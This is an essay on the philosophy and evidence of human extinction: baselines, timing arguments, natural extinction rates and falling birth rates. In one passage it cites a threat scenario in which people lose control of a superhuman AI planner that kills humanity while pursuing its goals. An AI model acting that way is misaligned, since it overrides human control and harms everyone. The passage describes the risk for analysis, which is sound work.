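# Whether a future without humans is a coherent baseline for judging extinction risk

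## What it means to treat a future without humans as the baseline

Much philosophical and scientific work on human extinction takes a world in which humans go on existing as the baseline and treats extinction as a departure from it. Some people instead take a world without humans as the baseline. Humans have been on Earth for a small part of its history and will not be there forever, so their absence can seem like the normal state and the human period like an interruption. On this view, human extinction this century would only bring forward something that was going to happen anyway.

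Written out in full, the reasoning has four steps. They are a reconstruction, since the idea tends to turn up in fragments.

1. Humans will be gone eventually.
2. So a future without humans is the normal course of things.
3. So losing humans soon would depart only a little from that course.
4. So the risk of human extinction, including extinction from AI, is not urgent.

The philosopher Toby Handfield comes close to describing the whole attitude in *A good exit*. He takes it as known that the species will not last forever, and mentions that one possible response to present dangers is to "shrug off extinction as nothing special". Someone who responds this way can still want to prevent famines and storms because they hurt people, but she denies that the possible end of the species gives her any further reason to act. Handfield himself defends a position somewhere between this view and the belief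 that extinction would be a catastrophe unlike any other.

The premise that humans will be gone eventually has wide support. Handfield bases it on cosmology, arguing that the stars will go out and too little energy will remain for living things. Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a philosophers' blog post announcing a survey, calls the end of humanity a near certainty, though one reader objected that this assumes the Abrahamic religions are false. But many who accept the premise reject the conclusion. *What do we do about the inevitable*, an online forum post about AI, says that every species dies out given unlimited time and compares this to a person discovering that she will die, but maintains that something should still be done. IAI's *Is extinction bad*, an essay about animal species from the Institute of Art and Ideas, similarly argues that extinction is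 inevitable but its timing is not, so there is reason to care about the animals that humans are now wiping out.

AI appears in the last step because some researchers regard it as a possible cause of extinction within decades. *Extinction of the human species*, Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of the possible causes, describes the scenario researchers discuss most, in which people build a system with superhuman planning ability, lose control of it, and die because it pursues its goals without regard for their survival. He calls the matter controversial. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers published in 2024, 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to advanced AI causing extinction or an equally bad outcome. Many research leaders consider such outcomes highly unlikely.

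### Three meanings of "baseline"

A *forecast baseline* is what will happen if nobody acts to change it. A doctor gives this kind of forecast when she says that a forty-year-old patient will die someday, with or without treatment. A *comparison baseline* is the alternative that someone compares an outcome with when calling it better or worse. A commuter who reaches the office at ten calls herself an hour late because her usual train would have got her there at nine. A *zero point* is the outcome that someone assigns the value 0 on a scale. The Celsius scale puts 0 at the freezing point of water and the Fahrenheit scale puts it lower, but the warmer of two days is the same on both scales.

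The claim that humans will eventually be gone is a forecast, and so is the claim that their absence is "the normal course of things", if "normal" means only "to be expected". The claim that losing humans soon would be a small departure is a comparison, and it does not follow from the forecast. Suppose the forty-year-old patient has pneumonia. Without antibiotics she dies this week, and with them she probably lives another forty years. She will die someday in either case, so that fact does not help us decide whether to treat her. Anyone who moves from "she will die someday" to "it matters little whether she dies this week" has switched from the forecast baseline to the comparison baseline, and the four-step reasoning contains the same switch.

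Philosophers who write about the harm of death have made the comparison precise. Handfield cites a principle from the philosopher Ben Bradley, on which the value of an event for a person is

value of the event = V(what actually happens) − V(the most similar course of events without it),

where V stands for how good each course of events is, in itself, for that person. If the patient's life would contain forty good years without treatment and eighty with it, her death this week has a value of 40 − 80, a loss of forty good years. Handfield himself needs only a weaker condition, which he applies to persons and species alike: an event is bad for someone only if things would have gone better for them in some reasonably similar course of events without it.

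The alternative to extinction soon is extinction later, since eternal survival, as Handfield points out, does not seem physically possible. These two outcomes may still differ greatly. If E is the early date and L the later one, the loss from extinction at E rather than L is V(extinction at L) − V(extinction at E). The premise that humans will be gone eventually implies only that L is finite, so L could fall two hundred years after E or a hundred million.

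Concluding that the loss is small therefore requires a further premise. One option is that the interval between the two dates is short. Another is that its length makes no difference, which the philosopher James Lenman has argued is true from an impersonal standpoint. A third is that the lives people would lead in that time would add nothing of value. Each premise requires its own evidence or argument, because none of them follows from the fact that the end will come.

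Part of the reasoning's appeal probably comes from looking at a single distant moment. In a year far enough ahead, there are no humans on either course of events, so the two courses look alike. Similarly, the patient is dead in the year 2200 whether or not she took the antibiotics. Comparing the two courses only in that year leaves out all the earlier differences between them.

People can also confuse the zero point with the comparison baseline. One item in the survey that Daily Nous announced asked philosophers whether "a world without humanity would, all things considered, be good". A reader pointed out that this could mean good in absolute terms or better than a world with humans in it, which are very different questions. The first needs a zero point and the second needs a comparison baseline. The choice of zero point alone cannot make extinction a minor matter. Giving an empty world the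 value 0 can seem natural, since nobody is there to gain or lose. If a populated future then scores 100, extinction means a loss of 100. If the populated future scores 0 instead and the empty world scores −100, the loss is still 100.

### When a baseline is coherent

A baseline is coherent if it stays the same on both sides of a comparison and if redescribing the same facts doesn't change the verdict.

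Suppose an official has to decide whether to fund a safeguard against some extinction risk. She objects that it is expensive and achieves nothing in the end, because humans will be gone anyway. She is judging the lives from the standpoint of a distant future without people, but the money from the standpoint of next year's budget. From the distant standpoint, the money and whatever people might have bought with it are worth nothing either, so she loses her objection to the safeguard along with the case for it. If she instead judges both from the ordinary standpoint, she has to count the lives.

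Describing the same outcomes in two ways can reveal a different error. Suppose humans die out in 2100 in one history and a hundred thousand years later in another. A person can describe the difference as bringing forward an extinction that was coming anyway, or as cutting off a hundred thousand years of human life. Someone who finds the difference trivial under the first description and terrible under the second has no settled view of the histories, which are the same under both. Similarly, "preventing" extinction now and "postponing" it describe the same act if extinction is certain in the long run.

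Both conditions concern consistency, and a consistent view can still be wrong. For example, a person who gives no weight to anyone not yet born can satisfy both conditions and rank every pair of histories without contradiction. Whether she is right to give those people no weight is a question about value, which we can't settle by checking her view for consistency.

### What counts as extinction

In *‘Humanity’*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns gives the simplest definition of extinction, which is that a species is extinct when its last member has died. Humans would therefore become extinct when the last *Homo sapiens* died, just as the dodo did when the last dodo died.

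Very few imaginable disasters meet this definition. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that a cause of extinction would have to eliminate virtually all humans across the many environments they live in, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. Many more disasters would count as global catastrophes, though researchers have not agreed on a threshold. One proposal sets it at ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, another at the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. One team of modellers estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocked the sunlight. Another team, which modelled a smaller exchange of weapons, expects less soot and milder effects. Even under the first team's estimate, about three billion people would survive, and ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that a nuclear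 war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly.

Finneron-Burns doubts that the species definition captures what people care about. In her Last Man Standing case, a disaster leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can barely survive and have children but can never rebuild the population. Humans are not extinct, yet she doubts that anyone who worries about extinction would be comforted that a few happy people had survived. In another case, a virus takes away everyone's power to reason, so the species lives on without language, art or science. These examples show that extinction is not the only outcome worth avoiding. They are weaker grounds for changing the definition, because we can say that a disaster with survivors was nearly as bad as extinction, or just as bad, without calling it extinction.

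A future without humans could still contain their successors. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of the idea of human extinction, distinguishes in Salon (2023) between terminal extinction, in which the species disappears forever, and final extinction, in which it also leaves no successor. But in the discussion at Daily Nous, Torres made the absence of successors part of terminal extinction. Some philosophers define "human" so broadly that artificial descendants could qualify. Under that definition, the last *Homo sapiens* could die without humans going extinct.

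### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres also separates two stages of extinction. *Going extinct* is the process of the last humans dying out, including any suffering and early death. *Being extinct* is the state of the world after the last human has died. This is like the difference between dying and being dead. A person may fear the pain of dying but feel nothing about no longer existing, or may dread both.

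Nearly everyone who has written on the subject agrees that extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it made people suffer or killed them early against their will. It might also involve suffering that no other disaster brings. In an ordinary catastrophe, people can console one another with the thought that life will go on somewhere. Torres points out that the last generation could not do this if it knew what was coming. Writers disagree about what to add to this judgment, and Torres sorts their answers into three groups.

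On *equivalence views*, human extinction is bad only insofar as the process of going extinct is bad. If everyone freely decided to have no children, and the population dwindled over a century or so without hardship, then on these views nothing bad would have happened.

On *further-loss views*, being extinct is a loss in addition to the harm of going extinct. Supporters disagree about what is lost. Some point to the happiness of people who will never live, others to unfinished projects such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, and others to the disappearance of the only beings known to act for moral reasons. All of them can object even to a painless extinction. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person being celibate, but he thought it would be the greatest conceivable crime if everyone refused to have children.

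*Pro-extinctionist views* hold that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, either because life contains so much suffering or because humans do so much damage to other living things. Most people who hold such a view reject killing. David Benatar, its best-known living defender, accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children. The Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe group that has called for the murder of everyone, is a rare exception. Pro-extinctionists also disagree about the zero point. The philosopher Simon Knutsson considers an empty world the best possible one but declines to call it good. Benatar, as Torres reads him, would call it good, because he counts the absence of pain as good even when nobody is there to enjoy it.

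Torres illustrates the three families with a graph of an imagined catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, and the vertical axis shows how bad the catastrophe is. All three families share the same steadily climbing line until the last death, assuming for simplicity that each death adds the same amount of badness. When deaths reach 100% of the population, the line levels off for an equivalence theorist, jumps for a further-loss theorist, and falls for a pro-extinctionist. The height of the jump depends on how much the further-loss theorist thinks the world has lost. Derek Parfit would draw an enormous jump, because he held that the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying is far greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying. Because the horizontal axis counts deaths in a catastrophe, the graph cannot show extinction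 through falling births, which is the case where equivalence and further-loss theorists disagree most sharply.

Torres applied this scheme to artificial superintelligence in a 2025 article. In a published reply, *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Murilo Vilaça (2026) agrees that the topic is relevant but says Torres's argument needs correcting at several points. The scheme is still useful for sorting positions, even for readers who don't accept Torres's conclusions about them.

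Each of the three lines begins at no deaths and no badness, so the baseline is a world in which the catastrophe does not happen, rather than a future without humans. The four-step reasoning has most in common with the equivalence view, since neither gives any weight to being extinct. But an equivalence theorist has no reason to accept that the risk is not urgent. An AI that killed everyone would kill more than eight billion people, which on the equivalence view is the worst possible catastrophe, because no other could have as many victims. Torres, who holds an equivalence view with some qualifications, wants people to work to prevent it. The only extinction an equivalence theorist would see no reason to prevent is one that harmed nobody, such as a freely chosen end to having children, and she would think this even if humans could otherwise have lived forever.

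## What the natural record says about how long humans will last

The most obvious evidence that humans will eventually go extinct is that more than 99% of all species that have ever existed already have. May (2012), in *Q&A*, reproduces estimates by the palaeontologist David Raup, who put the average lifespan of a mammal species at about 1 million years, or 1 to 2 million for mammals of the Cenozoic, the era that began when the dinosaurs died out. Invertebrate species last about 11 million years on average. *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales* gives a somewhat longer lifespan for Cenozoic mammals in North America, 2.3 million years, based on more than 3,000 fossil species.

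Hominin species, which include humans and extinct relatives such as *Australopithecus*, seem to have had shorter lifespans. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, cite a median of about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. But *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years.

*Homo sapiens* is young by comparison. Anatomically modern fossils from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, and a fossil from Morocco is about 315,000 years old, though its skull may be more primitive. A species' oldest known fossil rarely comes from its first members, so *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins* (van Holstein and Foley, 2024) uses a statistical model to allow for missing fossils. It dates the origin of *Homo sapiens* to 320,000 or 330,000 years ago.

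Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite evidence from many groups of species that the risk of extinction stays roughly constant however long a species has existed. If that is right, a species that has lasted 300,000 years can expect as much further time as a new one, and a typical mammal species in our position would last another one to two million years on average. Subtracting our age from the mammal average, which leaves about 700,000 years, would therefore underestimate the time remaining.

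The Sun sets a later limit. In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2022) says that Earth will remain habitable for roughly one billion years, until the Sun makes it too warm. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the limit for animals later, at up to several billion years. Humanity could outlast both dates, since a technological civilization might block some of the sunlight or move elsewhere, and other parts of the universe may stay habitable for far longer. Handfield relies on the last limit, when too little usable energy remains anywhere to support life. The forecast therefore looks sound, but "eventually" could mean anything from about a million years to many billions.

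### A bound on the natural extinction rate

The natural extinction rate is the yearly chance that humans die out from causes they did not create, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Nobody can measure it by counting human extinctions, since there have been none. Adding up the known hazards would leave out undiscovered ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid both problems by asking which rates are consistent with humans having survived this long.

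If the rate is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving for t years is

P(survival for t years) = e^(−μt).

Suppose μ were 1 in 14,000. The chance of lasting 200,000 years would then be less than one in a million. If μ were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten. A very low rate, such as 1 in 100 million, would make survival for 200,000 years almost certain. Since humans did survive, the high rates become implausible in proportion to how improbable they make that survival. A longer record of survival rules out more:

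| Survival counted from | Years survived | Yearly rate probably below | Yearly rate almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The "probably" column gives the extinction rate at which survival would be ten times less likely than at a very low rate, and the last column gives the rate at which it would be a million times less likely. These are upper bounds, so the true rate could be much lower. Baum gets about 2 in a million per year using 1/(3n), a standard formula for the rate of a failure that has not happened in a record of n years.

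Other evidence fits the bounds set by 200,000 years of human survival. The highest extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 per million species each year, well below those bounds. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit Earth about once every 6 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions occur once every 17,000 years, according to one study. That rate is close to the weakest bound, but such eruptions do not usually threaten the species. The largest of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

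### Whether only survivors can make the calculation

One objection to this method is that if our ancestors had died out, nobody would be here to estimate the extinction rate. Suppose a species needs 200,000 years to develop science. Then any species that can date its own fossils will find that it has survived at least 200,000 years, however dangerous its world is. Our long record might therefore reflect luck rather than a low risk of extinction.

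Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer by modelling the time a species needs to become capable of such observations. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years and science typically took a million years to develop, very few species would reach science, and those that did would get there unusually fast, after about 1,000 years on average. Humans took far longer, so our long history is still evidence against a high extinction rate. In their simplest model, correcting for survivorship raises the bounds by less than a factor of two, however slowly science tends to develop.

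The answer fails if science must always take close to 200,000 years to develop, because we could then learn almost nothing from the record. The paper calls this implausible, partly because modern behaviour appeared at different times in different places. It was widespread in Europe and western Asia by about 45,000 years ago, but signs of artwork and advanced tools in Africa date from 164,000 years ago.

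In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that no correction is needed. He imagines Jill, a Martian whose existence doesn't depend on what happens on Earth. When she learns that humans have lasted 200,000 years, she can surely treat this as evidence that their extinction rate is low. Humans have the same evidence, and being human rather than Martian is not itself evidence about the rate. According to Thomas, the correction is mistaken because it takes for granted that humans survived long enough to develop science, and that survival is itself evidence of a low rate. When he includes all the evidence, the likelihood of each rate μ is the original e^(−μt) times a constant that doesn't depend on μ, so the original bounds are unchanged.

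Thomas acknowledges that his argument depends on contested views about how people should reason about their own place in the world, so a reader could reject the step from Jill to us. But unless science could never have come early, the two sides arrive at similar bounds, and the dispute makes little difference to the forecast.

### How little "eventually" says about "soon"

If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant p, the chance of extinction within n years is

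1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the annual chance of human extinction is 1 in 1,000,000, which is near the natural rate, the chance over the next hundred years is about 0.01%. If the annual chance is about 1 in 550, the chance over the century is about 17%, or one in six. The philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, gave an estimate of this size in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, but his estimate covers all existential catastrophes in the coming century, including disasters that people survive but never recover from.

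A 17% risk of extinction this century is more than 1,600 times higher than a 0.01% risk, but over a billion years, extinction is nearly certain in both cases. Even a risk of 1 in 100 million per year would leave humans with less than a 0.01% chance of lasting that long. So the fact that humans will be gone within a billion years is almost no evidence about whether the risk this century is 0.01% or 17%.

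Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, warns against a related confusion, in which people arguing for reducing existential risk focus on the cumulative risk over a long time instead of the risk in each period. To have even a 50% chance of lasting a billion years, humans would need an average yearly risk below about 1 in 1.4 billion, so a large reduction in this century's risk alone could leave the cumulative risk almost unchanged.

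Assuming a constant risk is also a simplification, especially in the second case. Ord's estimate covers only one century and doesn't imply that every later century will be as dangerous.

### Where the natural record stops helping

Humans are unusual in living almost everywhere, numbering in the billions and eating almost anything. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that all three traits tend to protect a species from extinction. *Dietary specialization is linked to reduced species durations in North American fossil canids*, for example, links narrow diets to shorter species lifespans among extinct relatives of dogs and wolves. An estimate based on the average mammal species may therefore overstate humans' risk of extinction from natural causes.

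Modern life may have made some natural hazards worse, however. Mani, Erwin and Johnson argue in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that the risks from eruptions and impacts have grown as societies have become more complex. Baum argues that 200,000 years of survival, mostly by small groups of foragers, is weak evidence of how a global civilization would cope. His argument is strongest for the collapse of civilization, which foragers could not have suffered. For extinction, the record is still a useful benchmark. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who puts the risk of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 per year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on their tightest bound.

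We have hardly any record for risks that humans created. Applying Baum's formula to the 77 years between the first nuclear weapon and his paper gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 230. That number is high only because the record is short, and the formula would give the same result for a harmless invention of 1945.

ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes in a 2025 review that human extinction from natural causes is extremely unlikely. The chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide will hit Earth in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000, and many such impacts would leave survivors. Volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh also considers a natural pandemic very unlikely to be the main cause of extinction, because the disease would have to reach nearly all humans and kill or sterilize nearly all of them.

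ÓhÉigeartaigh is much less certain about human-made causes than about natural ones, and thinks that technologies nobody has developed yet plausibly pose the greatest direct risk. More than half of Ord's one in six estimate comes from AI, which he gives a one in ten chance of causing extinction this century. He puts the risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30, while other researchers call the chance of extinction from an engineered disease "extremely low". A 2008 survey of experts on global catastrophes put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19%. ÓhÉigeartaigh treats all of these estimates as subjective judgments that involve some guesswork. They could be badly wrong in either direction, and they can't be checked against the natural record because it contains no period in which a species had these technologies.

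### Ending by evolving into another species

A species can also end without dying out. The small early horse *Eohippus* no longer exists, but today's horses descend from it. May calls this pseudo-extinction.

Pseudo-extinctions complicate the figures for species lifetimes. *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales* explains that palaeontologists generally recognize a new species when a new trait appears in the fossils. Some of the lifespans behind the mammal average may therefore measure how long a population took to change its bones or teeth, rather than how long it took to die out.

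If *Homo sapiens* gradually evolved into another species, that would count as human extinction in the species sense, but there would be no last generation and nobody would have to die early. Every child would belong to the same species as her parents, even though people a million years apart might not. So a forecast that *Homo sapiens* will be gone in two million years is weaker evidence for an empty world than it seems, because billions of our descendants could be alive then.

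The same distinction affects the bounds on the natural extinction rate. The tightest bound, 1 in 870,000 per year, is based on the genus *Homo* surviving for two million years, even though several of its species ended in that time. It therefore limits the chance that the whole genus dies out, but a single species within it could be more likely to end.

### Falling birth rates

Some writers expect humans to disappear by having too few children. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) argues that people could become the first species on Earth to end itself knowingly, in a slow and "benign" way. It also suggests that the same thing may happen to intelligent species elsewhere, which would help explain why astronomers have found no sign of them.

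*Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) projects that the last humans will die in 2394. It measures how fast the ratio of children under five to adults aged 15 to 44 has been changing over five-year periods, and extends that trend. It also cites the science writer Henry Gee, who expects extinction within 10,000 years. Natural causes could not justify Gee's forecast, since even a rate of 1 in 87,000 per year gives only about an 11% chance of extinction in that time. His reasons are mostly about how people live now, including contraception, the cost of raising children, climate change and dependence on a few crops.

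Population decline is a far more ordinary prediction than extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that research increasingly suggests the world's population will peak and begin to fall within this century. He also mentions concerns that widespread chemicals are reducing fertility, but thinks it is too early to treat this as an extinction threat.

A falling population goes extinct only if the fall continues for a very long time. If every generation were a quarter smaller than the one before, it would take about 55 generations, or more than 1,600 years, for 8 billion people to become fewer than 1,000. The 2394 date is so much earlier because it assumes that the ratio of children to adults will continue its recent fall for more than three and a half centuries. A short trend is weak evidence for that, because birth rates depend on customs, costs and policies, all of which could change many times before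 then. A government that saw its population collapsing would also have several generations to respond.

Extinction through low birth rates would also require every group to fall below replacement and stay there, and a worldwide average doesn't show whether that will happen. A community of one million people that grew by a quarter each generation would pass 8 billion in about 40 generations, even if the rest of the world shrank. That growth might not last, since children often leave the communities they grew up in or adopt the habits of the people around them.

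## Whether certain eventual extinction makes the date unimportant

If humans will die out anyway, extinction soon is a small loss only if the date hardly matters. In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) argues that the date hardly matters from an impersonal standpoint, although people have good personal reasons to hope that extinction won't happen soon. Someone who takes an impersonal standpoint wants the world to go well but has no special tie to anyone in it, so if one of two strangers has to break a leg, she doesn't mind which.

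The argument runs as follows.

1. Humans will die out at some time.
2. So some generation will be the last.
3. The last generation suffers a special misfortune, because nobody will carry on what it cared about.
4. This misfortune happens once in every possible history, whether the end comes early or late.
5. From an impersonal standpoint, it makes no difference which generation suffers it.
6. So from that standpoint, it makes little difference when humans die out.

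Lenman concludes cautiously that, since the evils of extinction will happen sometime, their timing "makes no very obvious difference". To explain the misfortune in step 3, he compares the last generation to a couple who are counting on raising children and then discover that they can't. Much of what people work for, such as a political movement or a field of research, similarly depends on later people taking it up.

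The first five steps show at most that one harm is the same whenever the end comes. To reach step 6, Lenman also needs to show that nothing else important depends on the date. He defends part of this by denying that human history has a natural shape. A girl who dies at ten has missed most of a normal human life. But today will count as the childhood of our species if humans last for countless millennia, and as its old age if they vanish tomorrow. On his view, nothing about the species makes either length the proper one. The average lifespan of past species doesn't set a proper length either, because it only describes how long they happened to last.

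### Three histories

Suppose humans could die out in 100 years, a million years or a billion years. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume 100 million births a year and 25 years to a generation. Assume too that each history ends the same way, with a last generation of the same size that suffers equally.

| | Ends in 100 years | Ends in a million years | Ends in a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
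| Generations from now on | 4 | 40,000 | 40 million |
| Births from now on | 10 billion | 100 trillion | 100 quadrillion |
| Can people finish a task that takes 1,000 years? | No | Yes | Yes |

Let h be the harm to the last generation, and let A(t) be the value of everything else that happens between now and the end in year t. The value of a history is then

V(t) = A(t) − h,

and the difference between the first two histories is

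V(1,000,000) − V(100) = A(1,000,000) − A(100).

The harm h cancels, as Lenman argues it should, leaving the value of everything that happens in the 999,900 years between the two dates. That value could be positive or negative, since those years would contain friendships and discoveries but also wars and pain. Lenman's conclusion follows only if that value is roughly zero or doesn't count.

The last row of the table differs from the two above it because lives keep accumulating for as long as humans survive, while a task that takes 1,000 years only requires humans to survive that long. For someone who cares only about the task, surviving for a million years is much better than surviving for 100, but surviving for a billion is no better than surviving for a million.

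The harm to the last generation also cancels out only because all three histories end in the same way. Suppose the early end is a catastrophe that kills eight billion people, and the late end comes when a small population decides to have no more children. Preventing the catastrophe would then reduce that harm as well as postpone it. Handfield would say that this is a reason to spare people a terrible death and has nothing to do with how long the species lasts. The two are distinct, but an official deciding whether to prevent a particular catastrophe is choosing both how and when humanity will end, so she has to count both.

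The same reasoning applies to dates in the past. Fanciullo (2024) points out in *Why prevent human extinction?* that if humanity had ended in 1900, the world would have lost all the good in the lives of everyone who came later. That history would also have had exactly one last generation, so someone who accepts step 6 has to say that, impersonally, it would have been about as good as the actual one. Many people would find this hard to believe, but the test isn't entirely fair, because everyone who considers it owes their existence to the actual history.

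### The comparison with one person's death

Handfield approaches the question through the harm of death for an individual. The ancient philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, and Handfield suggests his reason was that we aren't around to experience it. Handfield replies that death harms a person by depriving her of benefits she would otherwise have enjoyed, whether or not she is there to notice. So a death at the end of the best life still open to her might not harm her at all. Judging the harm of a species' extinction likewise means comparing it with a later extinction.

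If Lenman's argument applied to individuals, it would imply that the date of a person's death is unimportant. A forty-year-old with pneumonia will die once with or without antibiotics, but the forty extra years of life from treatment still matter.

Lenman can answer that the patient is a single person, who would be there to enjoy the extra years, whereas most of a longer human history would consist of the lives of people who would otherwise never have existed. People who never exist don't miss anything. The disagreement therefore depends on whether such lives can make a history better. They can on the total view but not on person-affecting views, so the analogy with individual death doesn't settle it.

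### Why each last generation has a reason to postpone the end

Handfield gives a reason to postpone extinction that doesn't depend on counting extra lives as good. If Ana's generation has children, they can continue its work, and her life goes better than if her generation were the last. Her son Ben then belongs to the last generation and suffers the misfortune of having nobody to continue its work. But postponement hasn't made Ben worse off, because he would not otherwise have existed. As long as his life is worth living, postponement has helped Ana and harmed nobody.

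Ben's generation then faces the same choice, and so does every later one. Each time, postponing the end benefits people who already exist, and the people who bear the misfortune instead have no complaint. Handfield therefore concludes that reasons based on making particular people better off always favour continuing.

This is compatible with step 4 of Lenman's argument. Each history still contains one misfortune, so they tie if we count misfortunes. Comparing them person by person favours the longer history, because someone gains and nobody loses. Handfield calls the reason partial, meaning it has extra force for the people whose projects are at stake, but he adds that a kind outsider would also want Ana's projects to succeed.

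How long a future this reason favours depends on how long people's projects need successors. Handfield assumes that they need them for a substantial but limited period. If so, people alive today have a strong reason to prefer a million years to 100, but little or no reason of this kind to prefer a billion years to a million. People alive a million years from now would have a reason of this kind to prefer the billion. The claim that extinction soon is a minor matter therefore fails most clearly for the near dates it concerns, because extinction on those dates would cut short the projects of people already alive.

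### Whether ending will someday be better

Handfield also argues that impartial reasons, which count everyone's good equally, will eventually favour ending the species. He uses a simple model in which the wellbeing of generation i is

w_i(n) = p_i + s_i(n).

Here n is the total number of generations, p_i stands for the private goods that generation i produces and enjoys itself, and s_i(n) stands for the shared goods that generation i gains when later generations carry on its projects. Either term can be negative. For instance, someone's life might go worse if her descendants destroyed the just institutions she helped build.

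Suppose the tenth generation has private goods worth 5. If it is the last, it has no shared goods and its wellbeing is 5. If an eleventh generation follows and continues its work, the tenth gains shared goods worth 3 and its wellbeing rises to 8. Now suppose the eleventh generation would live in constant pain, with private goods worth −20. The tenth generation would benefit from having children, but it would be impartially better if those children never existed. Handfield calls this a tragic conflict.

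The conflict arises only when every later generation would probably have a terrible life. A few bad generations would not be enough, because a long and happy period might follow them. Handfield considers such a time almost certain to come if humans survive long enough, because the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable and usable energy will eventually run short everywhere else.

His argument rests on a moral premise and a physical one. The moral premise is that it would be better for a population not to exist if everyone in it fell below some low enough level of wellbeing. This is hard to deny, even for someone who thinks additional happy lives make the world much better.

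Handfield's physical premise is weaker than he needs. Physics implies that at some point nobody will be able to live, but not that a long period of miserable lives will come first. People who saw their energy running out could have fewer children and share what was left among a smaller population. The last generations would then be small, but they might not be wretched. Handfield could fairly reply that people who dwindle in this way are ending the species on purpose, as he thinks they should, but their choice would be much less tragic than the one in his model.

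His argument also does not support ending the species now. He says that even the worst climate change or nuclear war would probably leave some chance of later generations flourishing, so anyone who thinks good lives add value should keep an open mind. Ending it too early would also be a mistake that nobody could correct, whereas people who continue for too long can still stop later.

If Handfield is right, step 6 of Lenman's argument is false. Suppose humans could live well for 900 million years and would then suffer for 100 million more. A history that ended after 900 million years would be better than one that lasted a billion, so the date would matter even from an impersonal standpoint.

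### Whether a long history is good in itself

Some people may feel that it is simply better for a species to last longer. Handfield finds the same idea plausible for an individual life. Mozart died young after composing an enormous amount, and Haydn produced a similarly impressive body of work over a much longer life. If their lives were otherwise equally good, Haydn's might seem preferable.

Handfield then imagines two human species. One has a population about the size of New York City's and dies out quickly, while the other has one about the size of the English town of Swindon's and lasts far longer. Each life in one species has an equally good counterpart in the other, so the species differ only in how their lives are spread over time. He sees no reason to prefer either species, though he admits that it is hard to argue about such matters without assuming what one wants to prove.

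Even if he is right, little follows from this about extinction soon. The short-lived species in his example has just as many good lives as the long-lived one. If humans died out this century, the people who would have lived later would never be born, rather than being born earlier.

Handfield also doubts the value of preserving the things humans have made. He imagines that a meteorite is about to wipe out humanity and all its works. In another version, the paintings in the Uffizi Gallery in Florence survive for a while with nobody to see them, but one person gets a painful kick in the shins before the end. He finds it very hard to believe that the paintings' survival would make up for the kick. Most of what people value in art depends on somebody being there to enjoy it, which is a reason to want people, and not only paintings, to survive.

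### Projects that need later people

Other reasons to want humanity to continue do not depend on the idea that adding happy people makes the world better. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler describes two cases. In the doomsday scenario, you live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid destroys Earth thirty days after your death. In the infertility scenario, taken from a P. D. James novel, nobody can have children any more, and the people now alive live out their lives as the last generation. Scheffler expects most of us to react with dismay and lose confidence in the value of many things we do. A cancer researcher might wonder why she should continue work that would not help anyone for decades. He concludes that the value we find in ordinary activities depends on people after us valuing similar things.

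Handfield treats this as the most powerful kind of reason to prolong the species. Whether it makes the date important depends on how long a future people need. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, a review of Scheffler's book of that name, distinguishes being demoralized because these are the last days from being demoralized because there will be a last day at all. Someone demoralized for the second reason would be as dismayed by an end in a billion years as by an end in 100. Handfield notes that some of Scheffler's comments suggest that only an infinite line of descendants would be enough. On that view, every possible history is ruined from the start and postponing extinction achieves nothing. But most people who have heard that the Sun will die don't abandon their work, which fits the more moderate view that an end in 100 years would be a serious loss to them and an end in a billion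 years would not.

In *Human extinction and the value of our efforts*, Trisel (2004) argues that even the moderate version exaggerates how much we need future generations. In his view, the significance of what people do doesn't depend on how long humanity or the universe will last, provided they judge it by reasonable standards. A nurse who relieves a patient's pain has done something worthwhile even if nobody is alive a century later. If Trisel is right, the last generation loses less than Scheffler believes, so there is less reason to postpone the end for its sake. But his argument also undermines the view that nothing in the human future matters because none of it will last, since a million years of work like the nurse's would have value too.

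Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that people in the past made grave sacrifices for future generations and the long-term future of the species, and that these sacrifices will be worthwhile only if future people exist and have lives worth living. They conclude that we would wrong the people who made these sacrifices if we let humanity end.

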